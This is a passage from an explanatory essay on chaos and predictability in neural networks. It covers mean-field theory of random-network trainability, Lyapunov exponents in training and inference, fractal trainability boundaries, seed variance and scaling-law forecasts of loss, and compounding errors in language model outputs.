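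Ammann granted that there were fewer visible successes than she would have expected, and this lowered her opinion of the approach somewhat. She also suggested that once a method succeeds, the mainstream absorbs it and people stop associating it with complexity research. For any given model, she proposed asking how much the added complexity improves its predictive power.

Neural networks with random weights are a good test case for Habryka's question. Physicists described them with a few averages and predicted, before any training, how deep a network could be and still learn.

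### Order and chaos from layer to layer

The work began with recurrent networks, in which units send signals back and forth instead of passing them through a sequence of layers. Sompolinsky, Crisanti and Sommers (1988), in *Chaos in random neural networks*, studied a model with N units and random connections. Nobody could solve the equations for every unit when N is large, but the total input to a unit is a sum of many random contributions, so it follows a bell curve whose width can be calculated. Physicists call this simplification mean-field theory, and in this model it becomes exact as N goes to infinity. They found that the network's behaviour depends on the gain, a constant for how strongly the units respond to one another. The activity settles down below a critical gain and is chaotic above it.

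In the original model, the largest Lyapunov exponent rises gradually from zero as the gain passes the critical value. *Discontinuous transition to chaos in a canonical random neural network* (Pazó, 2024) shows that chaos can also set in abruptly if the units respond more steeply to moderate inputs than to tiny ones. In *Lyapunov spectra of chaotic recurrent neural networks*, Engelken, Wolf and Abbott calculated all the exponents instead of only the largest, and found that the chaotic activity occupies far fewer dimensions than the network has units.

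*Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (Poole, Lahiri and colleagues, 2016) applied the method to deep networks by treating each layer as one step in time. It considered untrained networks, whose weights are still random. Each weight comes from a bell curve with mean zero and variance σ_w²/N, where N is now the number of neurons in the previous layer. Each neuron also adds a random constant, called a bias, with variance σ_b². Let q be the average squared input to the neurons of a layer. In a wide network, q changes predictably from layer to layer and usually settles at a fixed value, q*, within about four layers.

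Two slightly different inputs to the same network produce slightly different signals in each layer. How this difference changes depends on one number:

χ₁ = σ_w² E[φ′(√q* z)²]

Here φ is the activation function, which each neuron applies to its input and which is nonlinear, and φ′ is its slope. Poole and colleagues mostly used tanh, an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1. The variable z is a random number from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, so √q* z is the input to a typical neuron, and E is the average over z. Large weights amplify a difference between two signals, while neurons on the flat parts of the tanh curve shrink it, because their output hardly changes with their input.

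Each layer multiplies the average squared distance between two nearly identical signals by χ₁. The distance itself changes by a factor of √χ₁, so the Lyapunov exponent per layer is half the natural logarithm of χ₁. If χ₁ is 0.9, the squared distance after 50 layers is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005, of its initial value, and the distance is about 7 per cent of its initial value. If χ₁ is 1.1, the squared distance grows about 117-fold over 50 layers and the distance about 11-fold.

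Networks with χ₁ below 1 are in the ordered phase, where all inputs converge as they pass through the layers. A deep enough network in this phase gives the same output for a photograph of a cat and a photograph of a lorry. Networks with χ₁ above 1 are in the chaotic phase, where similar inputs move apart. Because tanh limits the size of the signals, the separation stops at the same level for every pair of inputs. Two photographs of one cat then end up as different from each other as either is from the lorry. In both phases, a very deep network loses information about which inputs were alike. With tanh and no biases, the boundary between the phases is at σ_w = 1. Biases raise this value because they push neurons towards the flat parts of the tanh curve.

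Poole and colleagues found that these predictions matched simulations of networks with 1,000 neurons per layer well. They called the behaviour transient chaos because the number of layers is finite. They also showed that it can be useful, because it lets a deep network compute functions that a shallow network would need a vast number of neurons to compute. When they fed a circle of inputs into a chaotic network, the circle became more and more tangled, and its curvature grew exponentially with depth.

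The theory is useful when the weights aren't known yet, since anyone who has them can compute the output. Two networks with different random seeds produce different outputs from the same photograph, but if both are wide, q and the similarity between signals change from layer to layer in nearly the same way.

### Predicting which networks can learn

Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Information Propagation*, used this theory to predict which networks can be trained. In the ordered phase the squared distance after l layers is χ₁ˡ times its initial value. This can also be written as e^(−l/ξ), where

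ξ = −1/ln χ₁

is the number of layers over which the squared distance falls to about 37 per cent. At χ₁ = 0.9, ξ is 9.5 layers. As χ₁ approaches 1, ξ goes to infinity. On the chaotic side, the formula for ξ is slightly different, because the signals approach a fixed separation instead of becoming identical, but it also goes to infinity at the boundary.

Training also requires information to travel backwards through the network. To work out how to change a weight in an early layer, the program passes an error signal, the gradient, back from the output, and each layer multiplies the gradient's squared size by χ₁. The early layers of a deep network therefore receive almost no signal in the ordered phase and an enormous one in the chaotic phase. Engineers had known these problems as vanishing and exploding gradients since the 1990s. Schoenholz and colleagues measured gradients in random networks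 with 240 layers of 300 neurons each and found the predicted exponential change over many orders of magnitude. The match was worse near χ₁ = 1, mainly because the networks were not infinitely wide.

They predicted that a network can learn only if its depth is not much greater than ξ. To test this, they trained fully connected networks, in which each neuron receives signals from every neuron in the previous layer, with 10 to 300 layers and a range of starting weights. They trained some to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and others to classify small colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset. On both datasets, networks learned when they had fewer than about 6ξ layers. This limit was the same for two training algorithms and did not depend on how long training lasted.

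Schoenholz and colleagues found the figure of six by comparing several multiples of ξ with the results, not by deriving it from the theory, and they could not explain it. The theory did predict how the limit varies with the starting weights, and that it rises without bound near χ₁ = 1. The table applies their rule to the ordered phase.

| χ₁ | Squared distance left after 50 layers | ξ (layers) | Deepest network expected to learn (6ξ) |
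|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | less than 10⁻¹⁵ | 1.4 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 0.005 | 9.5 | 57 |
| 0.99 | 0.61 | 99.5 | about 600 |
| 0.999 | 0.95 | 999.5 | about 6,000 |

A harder test involved dropout, a common technique that switches off randomly chosen neurons during training. If the same photograph passes through a network twice with different neurons switched off, the two signals differ and can never become identical again. Schoenholz and colleagues calculated that even a tiny amount of dropout removes the sharp boundary between order and chaos, so ξ stays finite whatever the starting weights. In their experiments, switching off as few as one neuron in a hundred limited trainable depth to about 100 layers. With dropout, gradients can keep a steady size while the similarity between signals is lost. The networks stopped learning where that similarity was lost, which showed that it matters more than gradient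 size.

Xiao, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of CNNs*, extended the theory to convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters and were then the standard tool for image recognition. They calculated that the boundary between order and chaos is the same as in fully connected networks. When they trained convolutional networks of 10 to 600 layers on MNIST, the limit of 6ξ that Schoenholz and colleagues had found in fully connected networks fitted again.

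Starting at χ₁ = 1 was not always enough. Xiao and colleagues trained a 4,000-layer network from ordinary random weights at the boundary, and it still got fewer than 60 per cent of the digits right after 90,000 training steps. Because χ₁ is an average, some differences between signals can still grow while others shrink, and these deviations multiply over thousands of layers. With orthogonal starting weights, which rotate a signal without stretching it, a network of the same depth reached 95 per cent after 10,000 steps. In convolutional networks, fine spatial detail also faded with depth, even at the boundary, and Xiao and colleagues solved this by putting all the initial weight at the centre of each filter.

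With both changes, they trained networks of 10,000 layers, which reached 99 per cent accuracy on MNIST and 82 per cent on CIFAR-10. The number of passes through the data needed for training did not depend on the network's depth. The networks used neither of the usual aids for training deep networks: residual connections, which add a layer's output to its input instead of replacing the input, and batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers.

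This was a modest engineering success. Other researchers had already trained networks of a thousand layers using those aids, and Xiao and colleagues found that accuracy on new images stopped improving after tens or hundreds of layers. Xavier Glorot and Yoshua Bengio had also published a good rule for choosing starting weights in 2010, which aims to keep signals and gradients about the same size in every layer. For tanh networks with equally wide layers and no biases, the rule gives σ_w = 1, which is exactly the boundary. The mean-field theory added a limit on depth for networks that start away from the boundary, and explained why dropout makes the limit unavoidable.

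This was a more impressive test of the theory. These networks have many thousands of interacting parts, and their response to an input is nonlinear and sometimes chaotic, yet researchers could use the rate at which differences between inputs grow or shrink to forecast which networks would learn.

Researchers have since applied the theory to other types of network. *Deep Learning Theory Review* (2019) lists several types of recurrent and residual networks, and describes the boundary as a necessary condition for training. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, are harder to analyse because each token's signal depends on the signals of other tokens. Farid's *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) reports that Cowsik and colleagues (2024) treated the tokens as interacting particles that move from layer to layer, and derived starting conditions under which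 deep transformers can be trained.

### Where the theory stops

Mean-field theory is exact only for infinitely wide layers. It seems to be a good approximation at ordinary widths, as *Universal Scaling Laws of Absorbing Phase Transitions in Artificial Deep Neural Networks* (2023) also suggests. But the approximation becomes less accurate near the boundary, where engineers most want to use it. Schoenholz and colleagues' version also excludes activation functions without an upper limit. These include the rectified linear unit, which leaves positive inputs unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. It was already the most common choice in 2016.

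A bigger limitation is that the calculation assumes random weights, and trained weights are not random. It can predict whether a network will start to learn, but not what it will learn or how it will respond to a question afterwards. Farid's measurements of GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019, show how much training can change. He measured how closely the signals for different tokens pointed in the same direction, on a scale from 0 to 1. With random weights, the figure rose from 0.19 to 0.80 over the twelve layers, as a simplified theory of transformers predicts. In the trained model, it began at 0.81 and stayed between 0.76 and 0.87.

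Depth is also a problem, because a Lyapunov exponent is strictly defined over unlimited time and language models have only about 6 to 100 layers. Researchers therefore use finite-time exponents, which average the growth of a small difference over the layers that exist. Unlike χ₁, these can be measured in trained networks, and they usually vary from one input to another.

### Exponents in trained networks

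In *Finite-time Lyapunov exponents of deep neural networks*, Storm, Linander and colleagues (2023) trained fully connected networks to sort points in a plane into two classes separated by a circle. For each point they calculated the largest finite-time exponent, which measures how much a small change in the input can grow on its way through the network. The exponents were high in a narrow ridge along the circle and low elsewhere. A good classifier needs this pattern, because a small step should change its answer only if the step crosses the circle.

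The chaos in these networks was limited. As Storm and colleagues added layers, the total growth on the ridge levelled off at roughly the amount needed to separate neighbouring points on opposite sides of it. They also trained networks that started slightly inside the ordered phase, at the boundary, or slightly inside the chaotic phase, and in all of them the exponents moved towards a spread around zero. The ridges faded in wider networks, which can separate the classes without them.

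On MNIST, a network with 16 hidden layers of 20 neurons had small or negative exponents for typical digits and large ones for ambiguous digits. It made more mistakes on images with large exponents, and networks trained from different starting weights gave less certain predictions for them. A user could therefore measure an image's exponent to judge how far to trust the answer. Many images remain easy to classify even though the network is highly sensitive to small changes in others.

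The evidence for language models is much thinner. Farid's paper is a single-author preprint, and he works at a company, Leo AI. He measured exponents in two Pythia models, whose developers published copies saved at many points during training. One has 70 million weights and 6 layers, and the other has 160 million weights and 12 layers. For each layer, he calculated how much the most amplified small change grew relative to the signal as a whole.

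Training made each layer much more sensitive on average. In the smaller model, the average exponent per layer rose from 0.75 to 2.32, so the most amplified change grew about tenfold relative to the signal at each layer, up from about twofold. In the larger model, it rose from 0.59 to 2.17. The exponent for the whole network, averaged over its layers, increased much less, from 0.87 to a little over 1.1 in the smaller model and from 0.45 to 0.58 in the larger, because the next layer usually does not strongly amplify the same changes as the layer before it. Adding up the layers' separate exponents would therefore greatly exaggerate the sensitivity of the whole model.

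These positive numbers do not show that Pythia is in a chaotic phase. They describe the worst possible small change, whereas χ₁ averages over random ones. Even in a random network exactly at the boundary, the most amplified change can about double in a single layer while the average squared distance stays the same. The figures for the whole network also include the general growth of the signal, which has nothing to do with sensitivity. And Farid used only eight prompts of 16 tokens each, so nobody knows whether large models behave in the same way. (He also studied how these models generate text.)

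### Physics or complex systems theory

By Ammann's definition, the work on random networks is a clear success for complex systems research. Physicists developed a tool for one kind of system, and others used it to predict the behaviour of a very different kind. The field also supplied some of the vocabulary. Around 1990 Christopher Langton, a computer scientist associated with the Santa Fe Institute, popularised the phrase "edge of chaos" for the boundary at which he thought systems compute best, and Schoenholz and colleagues use the phrase for the line χ₁ = 1.

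The calculation, though, is statistical physics. Sompolinsky and colleagues published theirs in a physics journal, and mean-field theory and phase transitions were established physics long before the Santa Fe Institute opened. The more recent *Universal Scaling Laws of Absorbing Phase Transitions in Artificial Deep Neural Networks* also draws on physics, comparing the boundary to transitions into a state that a system cannot leave, as when an epidemic dies out. In the ordered phase, two signals that have become identical stay identical. Under Krakauer's definition, which requires adaptation, a network with random weights would not count as a complex system, because it has not yet learned anything.

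Ammann's point about absorption may explain why complexity research gets little credit for some of its successes, but it is hard to test. To credit the field with this prediction, somebody would have to show that complexity research contributed something physicists would otherwise have missed. Habryka and Ammann did not discuss random networks, but Habryka remarked that when he looks for good mathematical models, he usually ends up studying biology, physics, AI or mathematics. This case fits his experience, because most of the credit belongs to physics.

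## How small changes affect a training run

Mean-field theory cannot forecast what a network will learn. To do that, researchers have to follow the network's weights through training. Training applies one rule repeatedly, as the logistic map does, so researchers can ask whether it magnifies small differences in the same way.

### Training as a repeated map

In its simplest form, called gradient descent, the rule is

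W → W − η ∇L(W)

Here W is the list of all the weights, and the gradient ∇L(W) gives the slope of the loss L with respect to each weight. The learning rate η scales how far the weights move downhill at each step.

Two copies of a network with slightly different weights take slightly different steps. In a direction where the loss has curvature h, each step with learning rate η multiplies a small gap between the copies by 1 − ηh. The gap shrinks if h is between 0 and 2/η. It grows if h is negative, as at the top of a hill. It also grows if h is greater than 2/η, because the step overshoots the valley floor and lands higher up on the other side.

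Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa (2025), in *Leveraging chaotic transients in the training of artificial neural networks*, illustrate this with a single weight w and the loss w⁴/4 − w²/2, which has valleys at −1 and 1. The rule becomes

w → w (1 − η(w² − 1))

The curvature at the bottom of each valley is 2, so w can settle there only if η is below 1. If η is slightly above 1, w eventually alternates between two values, one on each side of a valley floor. At larger learning rates the map becomes chaotic. At η = 2, w stays within about 1.41 of zero, but a small error in w triples on average at every step.

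Real training is noisy because the program usually estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples. To isolate the map's own sensitivity from this noise, researchers give both copies the same batches in the same order, make the hardware add numbers in a fixed order, and change only the weights of one copy.

### One changed weight

In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) ran this test on ResNet-20, a convolutional network with residual connections and, in their version, about a million weights. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 up to a chosen step, copied it, changed the copy slightly and trained both to the end, usually 25,000 steps in all. The change was either random noise or an imitation of one extra training step on a different batch, scaled to the size they wanted. When they changed nothing, the two networks stayed identical.

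They compared the finished networks in four ways. The first was the distance between the two lists of weights. Networks with very different weights can still compute the same thing, so the second measure was the loss barrier, which is how much the loss rises at the worst blend of the two networks' weights. If both networks have a loss of 0.1 and the worst blend has a loss of 1.1, the barrier is 1.0 and the networks lie in different valleys of the loss. If blending in any proportion does not raise the loss, they lie in the same valley. The third measure was the barrier after matching up the two networks' neurons, since reordering neurons changes the list of weights without changing the output. The fourth was how similarly the networks represented the same images just before the output layer.

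Changing the starting weights by 0.01 per cent reliably sent the copy into a different valley, as did changing a single weight by about a ten-thousandth of the typical starting size. The single-weight change is well below the noise that ordinary hardware introduces by adding numbers in varying order. Anyone who repeats such a run with the same seed, but without controlling the hardware, should expect a different network.

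The same changes had much less effect when made after about 125 steps, 0.5 per cent of the way through training. After the halfway point, only a change of 10 per cent produced a barrier. Matching up the neurons did not lower the barriers, and the copies' internal representations differed, so the copies had probably learned different functions. Even so, every network in these experiments classified 88 to 90 per cent of new images correctly.

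Kwok and colleagues also looked for ways to make training less sensitive. A wider, shallower network helped, as did raising the learning rate more slowly at the start, but even the two together did not remove the effect. (The paper contradicts itself on whether larger batches help.)

Kwok and colleagues found that neither the distance nor the barrier grew exponentially over training, although the name "butterfly effect" suggests chaos, and they could not explain the growth they did see. The size of the initial change made almost no difference to the curves. One possible reason is that small gaps grew very fast in the first few steps and then slowed down. The results show extreme sensitivity to the starting weights but provide no Lyapunov exponent from which to calculate a predictability horizon.

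Fine-tuning, which means training an already trained network further on a new task, was usually much more stable. Kwok and colleagues took a larger network, ResNet-50, that they had trained on a dataset with 100 kinds of image, and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10. Changes of up to 1 per cent produced no measurable barrier. The weights still drifted apart, by nearly the same distance after a change of 0.001 per cent (39.4) as after a change of 1 per cent (40.4). In this case, it was possible to predict which valley the network would end up in, though not its exact weights.

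Results for language models were less consistent. On some tasks, longer initial training made fine-tuning BERT, an older Google model, more sensitive to small changes. The same happened with OLMo, a model with a billion weights, when Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned it on school mathematics problems.

### Oscillation and exponential growth

The sharpness is the largest curvature of the loss in any direction. In the one-weight example, gradient descent settles only if the sharpness is below 2/η, and engineers long used this as a rule for choosing learning rates. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) showed that in real networks the sharpness rises during training until it reaches 2/η, which is 200 for a learning rate of 0.01. The weights then oscillate across the steepest valley without diverging, and the sharpness stops rising. When the researchers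 lowered the learning rate mid-run, the sharpness rose again to the new, higher limit.

In this regime, known as the edge of stability, the loss goes up and down from step to step but falls in the long run. *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reproduces the behaviour with a simple function and proves why the sharpness ends just below the limit. None of this requires chaos, because an oscillation can be regular.

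In *Dynamical stability and chaos in artificial neural network trajectories along training*, Danovski, Soriano and Lacasa (2024) looked for chaos by measuring Lyapunov exponents. Their network had only 83 weights and learned to classify irises into three species using four measurements of each flower. They computed the gradient from all the training examples at every step, so there was no batch noise. At a learning rate of 0.01, nearly identical copies of the network drifted apart slowly and not exponentially, and their loss curves coincided. At a learning rate of 1, the gap usually grew exponentially at first, with an average exponent of about 0.33 per step, so it doubled about every two steps. This average is somewhat too high for the network as a whole because it leaves out roughly a tenth of the starting points, where they found no clear exponential growth. At a learning rate of 5, the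 weights switched between nearly periodic and irregular behaviour, and the network hardly learned.

Jiménez-González and colleagues repeated the measurement on a network with 64 hidden neurons and about 50,000 weights, which they trained on MNIST's handwritten digits. At a learning rate of 10, the exponent was about 0.68 per step, almost the same as for the logistic map at r = 4. With that exponent, a gap of 10⁻⁸ in each weight takes 27 steps to grow to about 1. In the experiment, exponential growth lasted about 30 steps. Halving the initial gap would delay the divergence by just one step.

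They also counted how many steps the network needed to classify 90 per cent of new digits correctly. Training was fastest at a learning rate of about 7.5, which is also where nearly every starting point began to show exponential growth. Jiménez-González and colleagues argue that mild chaos helps the network search among possible solutions. They found the same pattern with other datasets, activation functions and network designs.

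Their results show that chaos coincides with faster learning, but not that chaos causes it. Larger steps speed up training anyway until they become too large, and sensitivity could be a side effect of larger steps. Danovski and colleagues' preliminary tests on MNIST fit this explanation, because they found sensitivity even at a learning rate where training was slow and the loss fell smoothly.

In a follow-up paper, *Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics* (2026), Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa compressed each network's state to a single number per step and recovered nearly the same exponents. In one pair of runs at a learning rate of 10, the accuracies stopped moving together after about 20 steps, and the gap between the runs levelled off after about 24. They also trained 26 nearly identical copies of a network at each of many learning rates. The copies' final states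 were close together at learning rates below about 7.5 and spread out at higher rates. They note that runs can end in different valleys of the loss landscape and still have almost identical accuracy.

The exponential growth in these experiments is transient chaos, like that of the pinball between the disks, because it ends when the weights settle. The experiments also used unusually large learning rates that stayed constant throughout training. Kwok and colleagues used small batches and a learning rate that rose and then fell, as engineers usually do, and found no exponential growth. Further experiments are therefore needed to show whether the measured exponents apply to ordinary training.

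### The boundary between success and failure

If the learning rate is too high, training fails and the loss climbs towards infinity. Sohl-Dickstein (2024), in *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal*, mapped where this happens for a network with 16 hidden neurons and 272 weights. He gave each of its two layers its own learning rate and trained the network at every point on a 4,096 by 4,096 grid of learning rate combinations, about 17 million runs per image. He coloured the successful runs blue and the failed ones red. Then he zoomed in on the boundary about 50 times, doubling the magnification each time.

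A smooth boundary would soon have looked like a straight line. This one stayed intricate over more than ten powers of ten, until the computer ran out of digits. Such a shape is a fractal. Sohl-Dickstein found fractal boundaries in all six versions of the experiment, including one with random batches, one with a single training example and one whose neurons had no nonlinear activation function. The cause may be quite simple, as the title of *Complex fractal trainability boundary can arise from trivial non-convexity* (2024) suggests. (A loss is non-convex if it is not shaped like a single bowl.)

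The fractal dimension D of a boundary measures how intricate it is. D is 1 for a smooth curve and approaches 2 for a boundary that nearly fills the plane. It determines how much a forecaster gains from knowing the learning rates more precisely. Ten times more precision cuts the share of settings whose outcome is uncertain by a factor of 10^(2−D), which is 10 for a smooth boundary but only 2.8 for one of Sohl-Dickstein's networks, where D = 1.55. His highest value of D was 1.98, at which tenfold precision removes less than 5 per cent of the uncertain settings.

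Sohl-Dickstein's experiments show parameter sensitivity. In five of the six versions, he held the starting weights fixed and varied only the learning rates, which are constants in the rule, like r in the logistic map. In the sixth, he also varied the average starting weight. The failed runs are also not chaotic, because their loss grows without bound.

The fractal boundary also covers only a small part of the range of possible settings. Well inside the successful region, slightly changing the learning rate does not affect whether training works. Sohl-Dickstein points out that the best settings often lie near the boundary, which matters for automatic tuning. An engineer who wants a reliable run can choose a somewhat lower learning rate.

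In *Mapping the Edge of Chaos*, Torkamandi (2025) repeated the experiment with a small transformer of 95,973 weights, which learned to predict the next character in Shakespeare's works. He separately varied the learning rates of the attention layers, which combine information from different positions in the text, and of the rest of the network. The boundary between successful and failed runs had a dimension between 1.54 and 1.98, depending on the region. Random speckle would also have a dimension close to 2, so the highest values may reflect a zone where success is practically random rather than a finely structured boundary. Torkamandi also counted a run as successful only if its loss passed several fixed thresholds, so similar runs can be classified differently.

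### Ten seeds, similar scores

Engineers want to know in advance how well a network will perform, and rarely need to know its exact weights. Performance varies much less between runs than the weights do. *PolyPythias* (Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) examined 50 training runs of Pythia language models, ten at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. Each run had its own seed, which changed both the starting weights and how the program grouped the training text into batches. Every model trained for 143,000 steps on the same collection of about 300 billion tokens.

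For each model size, accuracy on multiple-choice tests was similar across seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues found only two runs that scored more than two standard deviations from the average for their size, both at 410 million weights. These were the only two runs whose loss had suddenly spiked during training. Models of every size and seed also started to improve at a similar point, after about 1,000 steps.

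The individual answers varied much more. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between seeds with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa peaked at about 0.7 early in training, then fell to about 0.5 and stayed there. If two models would agree on a quarter of the questions by chance, a kappa of 0.5 means that they agree on about 62 per cent. These models were small and often wrong, so some of the disagreement probably comes from guessing.

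The runs do not test for chaos, because the seeds changed the data as well as the starting weights. They do show which forecasts can survive all of this variation together. Nobody could predict from one seed's model exactly how another seed's model would answer a particular question, let alone its weights. But its average score and the stage at which it would start to improve were predictable. (Some abilities appear with one seed and not with another, and an average over many tests can hide this.)

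A likely explanation is that training can reach many good solutions. Research cited by Danovski and colleagues suggests that most valleys in a large network's loss are almost equally deep. Small differences then determine which valley a run ends in but hardly affect its final loss.

### Forecasting the loss

For a language model, the loss measures how little probability the model gives, on average, to the token that actually comes next. Researchers forecast it with a scaling law, a fitted formula that relates a model's loss to its size, data or computing power. OpenAI used this one for its language model GPT-4:

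L(C) = aCᵇ + c

C is the compute, or amount of computation, used in training. The constant b is negative, so the first term shrinks as C grows. The constant c is a floor that more compute cannot lower, because even a perfect model could not predict every word of a text.

Suppose that three small training runs give the first three losses in this table. (The numbers are invented, with a = 2, b = −0.1 and c = 1.5.)

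| Compute | Loss | Drop from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.500 (measured) | |
| 10 | 3.089 (measured) | 0.411 |
| 100 | 2.762 (measured) | 0.327 |
| 1,000 | 2.50 (forecast) | 0.26 |
| 10,000 | 2.30 (forecast) | 0.21 |
| 100,000 | 2.13 (forecast) | 0.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.00 (forecast) | 0.13 |

The second drop is about 0.8 times the first. Under the formula, this ratio stays the same for every further tenfold increase in compute, so a forecaster can fill in the remaining rows. The last row is a forecast for a run with 10,000 times the compute of the largest measured one.

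The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss on a body of OpenAI's own code by fitting the formula to models trained with up to 10,000 times less compute. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any results from that run, and reported that it closely matched the actual loss.

The method is sensitive to its constants. If the third measured loss in the table were 2.772, which is 0.01 higher, the final forecast would be 2.08 instead of 2.00. Someone who left out the floor and assumed that the whole loss falls by the same percentage with each tenfold increase would make a larger error, forecasting about 1.77. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) reports an error of this kind for the Pythia models, where a formula without a floor put the loss of the 12-billion-weight model 0.50 too low.

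Errors can be small with a better formula. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* used 221 runs of models with up to 4 billion weights to predict the loss of 24 larger ones. The average error was 1.34 per cent with one formula and 0.79 per cent with another. At a loss of 2.00, those errors are about 0.03 and 0.02, while the last tenfold increase in compute in the table lowered the loss by 0.13. Unlike OpenAI's forecast, these tests used runs that had already finished and covered a much smaller jump in scale. A formula can also predict too high a loss, as a widely used one did in *Configuration-to-Performance Scaling Law with Neural Ansatz* (2026) at the largest size tested, about a billion weights.

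*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) recounts how the two most influential studies of scaling laws, from 2020 and 2022, disagreed about how to divide extra compute between a larger model and more data. The 2020 study recommended enlarging the model much faster than the data, and companies that followed it trained their early language models on too little text. Later researchers traced the disagreement to choices of method that mostly affect small models. A survey also found many published scaling laws hard to reproduce.

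Lourie and colleagues blame poor tuning. They fitted scaling laws to models with 4 million to 34 million weights and tested the forecasts on one with 268 million. When they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size and kept the best, they could not find a usable law. With 64 combinations the law was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. The smooth curve therefore describes well-tuned runs, and a forecaster who includes badly tuned ones may see no pattern. They also warn that small errors compound when researchers extrapolate the loss, as in the table.

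These errors come from uncertain constants, imperfect tuning and the wrong choice of formula, not from a butterfly effect in training, and better experiments can reduce all three. A scaling law gives the loss for a given amount of compute, not for a given year.

### Whether larger models are less sensitive

The experiments on sensitivity used far smaller networks than the forecasts of loss did. Researchers have measured Lyapunov exponents of training in networks with 83 and about 50,000 weights, and fractal boundaries in networks with fewer than 100,000. Kwok and colleagues' largest model had a billion weights, but they only fine-tuned it. In 2024 Madaan and colleagues trained ten language models with 7 billion weights from different seeds. Their results show how much whole runs vary but do not isolate the effect of a tiny change.

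Cost is the main obstacle to measuring such an exponent in a frontier model. For each learning rate, Jiménez-González and colleagues used 50 starting points and five altered copies of each, or 300 training runs in all, and nobody will train a frontier model that many times for this purpose. A cheaper experiment would train two slightly different copies for only the first few hundred steps, when small networks are most sensitive to changes. This would show how fast a large model's weights diverge, but not whether the copies end up in different valleys of the loss landscape.

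The evidence on how model size affects sensitivity is mixed. Lourie and colleagues found that larger models are less sensitive to their settings. At 4 million weights, 7.9 per cent of the combinations of settings they tried came close to the best possible loss, compared with 28.1 per cent at 134 million. Kwok and colleagues also found that wider networks were more stable. But the only two PolyPythias runs with loss spikes were at the largest size, and longer initial training made some language models more sensitive in fine-tuning.

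Lourie and colleagues' result also doesn't show whether the fractal boundary becomes smoother in larger models. They measured how much of the range of settings works well, whereas Sohl-Dickstein examined the edge of the region that works at very fine scales. That region could grow with the model while its edge stayed just as intricate.

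## Whether small errors grow as a language model writes

A language model's weights stay fixed after training, but writing text is another repeated process, because each token the model writes becomes part of the input to every later step. A wrong or unusual token early in an answer can therefore affect everything after it.

The model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and the program that runs the model turns the scores into probabilities and uses them to pick the next token. A token's probability is proportional to e^(score/T), where T is a setting called the temperature. A higher temperature evens out the probabilities, so the program picks unlikely tokens more often. At temperature zero, it always picks the token with the highest score, so in theory the same prompt always produces the same text.

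### Compounding mistakes

In 2023 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued that this feedback makes language models hopeless at long answers, and that only a major redesign could fix it. Let e be the chance that a token takes the answer outside the set of acceptable answers. If e is the same for every token, and an answer that has left the set can never get back in, an answer of n tokens is right with probability

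(1 − e)ⁿ

| Length of answer | e = 1 in 1,000 | e = 1 in 10,000 | e = 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 1,000 tokens | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 10,000 tokens | 0.005% | 37% | 90% |
| 100,000 tokens | practically 0 | 0.005% | 37% |

*Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily and Hardly Do Easy Arithmetic* (2024) attributes to LeCun and colleagues the view that language models are "exponentially diverging diffusion processes". The formula describes a constant risk of failure at each token, not the growing gap between nearby paths found in chaos. Cutting that risk to a tenth lets a model write ten times as much with the same reliability, whereas a tenfold better measurement of the chaotic logistic map's starting value extends the forecast by only three or four steps.

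The formula also assumes that errors are independent. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) applies it to puzzles that take many moves, and states this assumption along with that of a constant error rate. It calls the result an upper bound, on the grounds that correlated errors can only make success rarer. This claim is doubtful. Suppose a model has a sound method for half of the puzzles and makes no errors on them, but gets 10 per cent of the moves wrong in the other half. Its average error rate is 5 per cent, for which the formula gives a 0.6 per cent chance of making 100 correct moves. The true figure is 50 per cent, because the errors are concentrated in attempts that were going to fail anyway.

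Some tokens are also riskier than others. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) proposes one error rate for the few key tokens where an answer can go wrong, and another for the rest, which grammar and context almost determine. If a 10,000-token answer has 50 key tokens, each with a one in a thousand chance of error, and the other tokens are always right, the answer will be correct 95 per cent of the time. But if the number of key tokens grows in proportion to the answer's length, the chance of a correct answer still falls exponentially, though more slowly.

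The weakest assumption is that a language model cannot recover from an early error. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) presents a formal model in which later tokens never undo an earlier error. That formal model also measures each output by its distance from a single reference text, although most questions have many acceptable answers. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) likewise says that a language model cannot roll back an early error on its own. A language model writing in the ordinary way cannot delete a token, but it can write that 17 × 24 is 418, check the multiplication and then give 408. The mistake stays in the text, but the final answer is right. Reasoning models, which developers train to write out long working before they answer, routinely correct themselves in this way.

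LeCun's definition of e allows for many acceptable answers. If an answer still counts as acceptable when the model makes a mistake and later corrects it, then e measures only irreparable errors, and nobody can estimate it by counting all mistakes. An error rate of one in a thousand sounds plausible for mistakes of any kind, but there is no reason to expect the same rate for irreparable ones.

### Errors in long tasks

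Some models do get worse after a mistake. In *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily*, models multiplying numbers often got the last digit of the product wrong, but they did better when the researchers supplied the correct earlier digits. Simple compounding doesn't explain this, because the last digit depends only on the last digits of the two factors. The paper suggests that a model's internal state may reflect that the text already contains an error, and that the model then continues it as the kind of text that contains errors.

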